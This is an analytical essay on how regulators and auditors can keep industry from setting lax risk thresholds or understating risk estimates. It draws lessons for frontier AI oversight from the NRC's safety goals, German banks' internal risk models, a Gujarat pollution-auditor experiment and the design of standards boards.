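Public authorities do not sell AI models, but they can still have reasons to accept too much risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, was responsible for both creating and regulating a civilian nuclear industry. In 1974, Congress moved regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but critics thought the old priorities remained. The Scientist's *The NRC Puts Safety Second* accused the new agency of being reluctant to resolve safety problems and hostile to public participation. Denton replied on the agency's behalf in *The NRC Doesn't Cut Corners on Safety* that its allegiance was to the public, not to the industry it regulated.

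The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sided with the critics. Its *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) concluded that the NRC had given way to the industry for nearly 20 years and left significant safety problems unfixed for years at a time. Neither side is neutral, since POGO's purpose is to find fault with government and Denton was defending his employer. But the NRC still faced the accusation people usually make against trade associations, even though it owned no reactors. A public authority also needs safeguards, and the NRC used several good ones when it chose how much risk to accept.

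### How the NRC chose its safety goals

Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear accidents but did not define it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators approved reactors for years without putting a number on the remaining risk. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain its safety philosophy better. The agency's advisory committee of reactor experts drafted numerical goals the following year.

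The industry had its own suggestions, including one from a trade association called the Atomic Industrial Forum.

| | Atomic Industrial Forum, 1981 | NRC proposal, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death for people near a plant | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% of the risk of sudden death from other accidents, and 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer |
| Yearly chance of severe core damage at a reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
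| Spending justified to spare one person one rem of radiation | $100 | $1,000 |

If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year and 1 in 500 dies of cancer, the NRC's two limits add up to about 1 in 400,000, a quarter of the Forum's figure. This comparison is rough because the Forum's limit applied to the most exposed person, while the NRC's applied to people near the plant more generally. The gap in spending is clearer. The Forum considered its $100 equivalent to $1 million for each life saved, which makes the NRC's figure equivalent to $10 million.

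The Forum and the NRC chose the same limit for core damage, probably because a melted core ruins the owner's reactor. Escaping radiation, by contrast, mostly harms other people. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, argued that protecting the investment in a plant often required more safety than the public would demand. But he wanted the NRC to set the rules for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites.

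Two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic proposed alternative limits for accidents that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each reactor in a given year. One limit allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths from such an accident, and the other allowed 0.1. The engineers could use their expertise to estimate how many people an accident would kill, but choosing between the limits was a value judgement.

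The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public-interest groups. It published its proposal for comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and issued the final policy in 1986. One commenter rejected any attempt by the agency to define acceptable risk (NRC, 2024). The NRC expressed its limits as a fraction of ordinary risks, so people who knew nothing about reactors could judge whether a thousandth was too much.

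Some of the changes made after public comment loosened the goals. The 1983 version dropped the aim of keeping society's risk as low as reasonably achievable. It also restricted the cost-benefit test mainly to plants that missed a goal, whereas the 1982 proposal would have used the test to find worthwhile improvements at plants that already met the numerical limits. Both changes suited plant owners, although the advisory committee and the public had also commented.

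The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. An AI regulator could hardly leave out deliberate misuse, which accounts for much of the danger. But it could still follow the NRC's procedure by publishing a numerical goal, comparing it with familiar risks and testing it for a trial period.

### The unpublished framework for frontier models

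In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The officials discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. A person familiar with the matter told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room.

The framework reportedly covers closed models, which developers keep under their own control, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. A company can then choose to submit its model for up to 30 days before release.

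The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer competitors' "government-approved" models. Others don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Smaller labs worry that arrangements like this will entrench the large developers of closed models. Leaving out open-weight models would also exclude the Chinese ones that most concern Washington.

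Advocates of stricter and lighter AI regulation both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Officials have good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Publishing the exact questions in a test of biological knowledge could help attackers and let companies train their models to do well on them. But the government could publish the level of risk it accepts without publishing the questions. The framework may be strict, since it would reportedly limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review, and many other proposals ignore internal use. But without the text, the public can't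 tell whether officials would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster or insist on 1 in a million.

The government also has an interest in fast progress. It wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and the NSA could use a model that finds software flaws. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a government counts all the harm from an accident but treats each dollar spent on caution as four because it fears losing a race. It would choose an accident probability of 1 in 5,000, twice the best level for society. A single firm with the same fear would choose 1 in 500, because it bears only 1 per cent of the harm.

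A government in a race is therefore still a much better judge than a company in a race, provided it counts the harm. If it counted only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because most of the victims would live abroad, it would accept a risk of 1 in 2,500. Some of the fear of losing the race may be justified. If losing would hurt the public, society should accept somewhat more risk to avoid it, but officials should have to make that argument openly.

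### German banks and their own risk models

A company that calculates its own risk can comply with a public limit and still defeat its purpose by reporting too low a figure. From 2007, international rules called Basel II let German banks use their own models to work out how much capital they had to hold. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators fixed the formula, and the banks supplied its main input, the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A bank that reported a lower probability needed less capital.

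*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly large, adopted this approach. Supervisors had to approve a bank's models before it could apply them to a group of loans, so the 45 banks switched gradually. During the switch, two banks might have lent to the same manufacturer and both estimated its chance of default, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital at that point.

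For the same borrower in the same year, banks reported a 22 to 29 per cent lower chance of default when the estimate affected their capital. The averages across all of the 45 banks' loans also look suspicious.

| Loans from 2008 to 2012 | Estimate affected the bank's capital | Estimate did not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
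| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, so they probably knew those loans were risky. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

The financial crisis does not seem to explain why so many borrowers defaulted unexpectedly. The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, including the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or slightly too pessimistic. The understatement was also larger at banks that had little capital to spare and so gained more from a low estimate.

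Behn and colleagues found that banks did not noticeably lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them, and the paper does not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks underestimated risk more on loans they made after the reform, which suggests that the models became less reliable once money depended on the results. An AI developer could also drift towards convenient assumptions without anyone deciding to mislead the regulator.

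Supervisors had approved all of these models, and banks had to validate them each year. But many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which is a lot for a public agency to check. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, and they support the later Basel III rules, which limit how far a bank's own models can reduce the capital it must hold. They also found that banks using their own models increased lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, so a rule that only large firms could afford to use helped them grow at the expense of smaller rivals.

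An AI regulator could limit a company's discretion by supplying some of the assumptions, such as how many groups might attempt a biological attack. The company would then measure only how often its safeguards failed, and an outsider could check the result by repeating the tests.

Such limits matter more for AI than for banking because mistaken estimates are harder to detect. A bank that reports a 1.8 per cent yearly chance of default for each of 50,000 similar loans should expect about 900 defaults a year, and 1,250 would be clear evidence that its estimate was too low. An AI company's estimate of the chance of a rare catastrophe cannot be checked against yearly counts in this way.

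### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outside auditor seems an obvious way to check a company's figures. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire one. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, mostly textile factories. A random 240 of them continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers changed the arrangement for the other 233 in four ways:

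- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to cover the cost of taking all the readings.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
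- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, plants hired their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers. Rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

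The four changes together reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the changes applied. The auditors therefore mostly knew how to do the job properly and did it when they no longer had to please the plant.

Plants also polluted less once they expected honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The average reduction is partly due to a few extremely polluting plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, and that rise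 could be due to chance.

The honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a very dirty plant could gain by becoming moderately dirty.

Gujarat already required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for false reports. These rules achieved little while auditors still depended on the plants for work, which is a reason to doubt that accreditation and rotation alone would keep AI auditors honest.

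The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes achieved by itself. Auditors reported sharply more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, if a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one.

### The auditors that AI companies will hire

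The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The commitments Stan describes resemble Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one.

| | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Audits under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The company, presumably |
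| Who repeats the measurements | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody, under the commitments so far |
| What the auditor checks | Pollution against a public limit | Whether the company's controls work as it intends |
| Who can act on a bad report | A regulator that can close the plant | The company and its board |

AI auditors may behave better than the auditors of Gujarat's industrial plants did, because they will work for famous companies under much closer public attention, and an auditor who missed a serious fault could lose every other client. But a firm that specialises in frontier AI has very few possible clients, so losing one would hurt it badly, whereas Gujarat's auditors could replace a lost plant with another.

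Most of the Gujarat reforms would be possible for AI. A government agency could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests. Repeating a test would be easier for an AI model than for a chimney, because a company can keep an exact copy of the model, whereas pollution changes from day to day. If an auditor had reported five results as better than they were, the second team would have about a two in three chance of repeating at least one of those tests.

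Finding a second team to recheck audits would be difficult. The colleges in Gujarat never competed with the auditors they checked, but few groups can test a frontier model well, and two that expected to check each other's work every year might both become lenient. Government testers could do the rechecks instead, if they had enough staff. An accuracy bonus would work only for results that somebody can repeat, such as how often a filter fails. Nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe, so nobody could score an auditor's estimate of it.

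### Who writes the rules for audits

Even an honest auditor can miss a danger if the rules for the audit are out of date. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to write and update those rules, much as accounting boards do for financial audits. It argues that a fixed standard goes out of date too quickly. ChatGPT's underlying model changed more than once within a year and gained the ability to handle images, so a test designed for the first version would have missed much of what later versions could do.

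A test also loses its value if a developer sees it beforehand. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. A standing board could keep replacement tests ready and control who saw them.

Some proposed audit rules would make it harder for a company to manage what the public learns. Auditors would report a serious fault even if the company repaired it before release, because the repair doesn't explain how the company came to build an unsafe system. Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, but the agreements would be public, so readers would know what an auditor could not discuss. Audits would also cover how the company is run, for instance by surveying employees about risks. Such a survey might have revealed the warnings at OpenAI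 before the Hugging Face breach.

The board would mainly protect the risk estimate from the conflict of interest. A financial auditor can report that a company owes more than it owns without deciding what should happen to the company. Similarly, an AI auditor could report that a model helps attackers and leave regulators and the public to decide whether to allow the model.

Manheim and colleagues do not always keep to this division, because they also want standard setters to define tests that a model must pass before its development or release can continue. A board with that power would decide how much risk is acceptable, so it would need as much protection from companies as a regulator does. The board's value would depend on its members and funders, but the proposal leaves its structure and funding to a coalition that includes AI companies. Manheim and colleagues accept that a board would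 not solve the problem of capture by itself.

### Boards, money and the power to object

The most common answer to who should sit on such a board is an independent majority, which is meant to stop companies from outvoting everyone else when the board chooses a threshold. A narrow majority may not do much. If all 10 of FINRA's industry governors want a lax rule, they need only two of its 12 public governors to agree. If each public governor had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the industry side would win about 73 per cent of the time.

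If the same board had 5 industry governors and 17 independent ones, the industry side would win about 4 per cent of the time. Real governors influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a large independent majority would still limit industry's influence much more than a small one. Even a large majority needs good evidence, and more independent members would not have given ACGIH's committee better data on chemicals.

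If all developers pay into one fund, an auditor no longer loses income by criticising one of them. But the auditor may still hesitate to recommend a rule that the whole industry opposes, because the industry still provides the money. A levy that Congress fixes for several years would help, since companies could not threaten to cut it during a dispute. Public money would be better for the small group that chooses the threshold.

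Funding public-interest members brings in people who would otherwise be absent, as health organisations were from the meetings on ASHRAE's ventilation standard in the 1980s. The standard improved after ASHRAE balanced its committee, but this is weak evidence that balance helps, because the change took years and public opinion on smoking was shifting at the same time. Civil society groups can attend JTC 21 but cannot vote, which is worth less than attending with a vote.

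To represent the victims of an AI accident properly, these members would need several years of guaranteed pay, access to the same documents as everyone else and their own technical staff. Hospitals, water companies and trade unions could each nominate a member. The members would sometimes disagree. For example, a hospital might want a powerful medical model released sooner than a water company worried about cyberattacks would. Such disagreement would help the board weigh benefits against harms.

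When a standard-setting body publishes its reasons, it is harder for it to present a value judgement as a technical finding, and outsiders can check its decision. Roach and Rappaport did this for ACGIH's 1976 chemical limits, but their check appeared in 1990, so openness exposed the problem without preventing it. Publishing reasons is more useful before a decision, as when the NRC asked for comments on its draft goals.

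A board should also publish dissent, including the risk level each dissenting member would have chosen. If most members accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk and two preferred 1 in 50,000, legislators would know that the experts disagreed by a factor of 50. A unanimous report based on a compromise would hide this. Members from industry could also dissent, which would help the public notice a limit that is too strict.

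The other measures help little if a standards board can ignore every objection. A government authority with the power to override the board can replace a lax threshold, as OSHA did for vinyl chloride. But OSHA acted only after workers had died, and an AI regulator may not get a warning on that scale before a catastrophe, so it would need the power to act on forecasts and test results.

An override also helps only if the government uses it well. Officials could use it to loosen a limit, or never use it because they depend on a few companies for information. Either failure would be harder to hide if the law required officials to publish their reasons whenever they changed a limit or declined a formal request to tighten one.

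No single safeguard protects both the threshold and the risk estimate well. The evidence is best for safeguards that protect the estimate, because researchers can compare a reported measurement with a true one. They cannot measure the correct threshold this way, so the evidence for safeguards that protect it comes mostly from individual cases.

| Safeguard | Decision it mainly protects | Evidence |
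|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, rechecks and accuracy pay for auditors | Risk estimate | Strong in one setting: with pooled pay, they cut false reports in Gujarat by about 80% |
| Pooled funding | Risk estimate | Part of the Gujarat reforms, with no separate measure of its effect |
| Limits on a company's choice of assumptions | Risk estimate | Moderate: German banks understated risk when they had discretion |
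| Audit standards board | Risk estimate | Untested for AI; accounting offers a precedent |
| Independent board majority | Threshold | Weak: FINRA has one and still faces complaints of leniency |
| Funded public-interest members | Threshold | Weak: ASHRAE improved after it balanced its committee, but slowly |
| Published reasons and dissent | Both | Moderate for reasons, from the NRC's goals and the later check of ACGIH's limits; little for dissent |
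| Government power to override | Threshold | Moderate: OSHA's vinyl chloride limit worked, but came after deaths |
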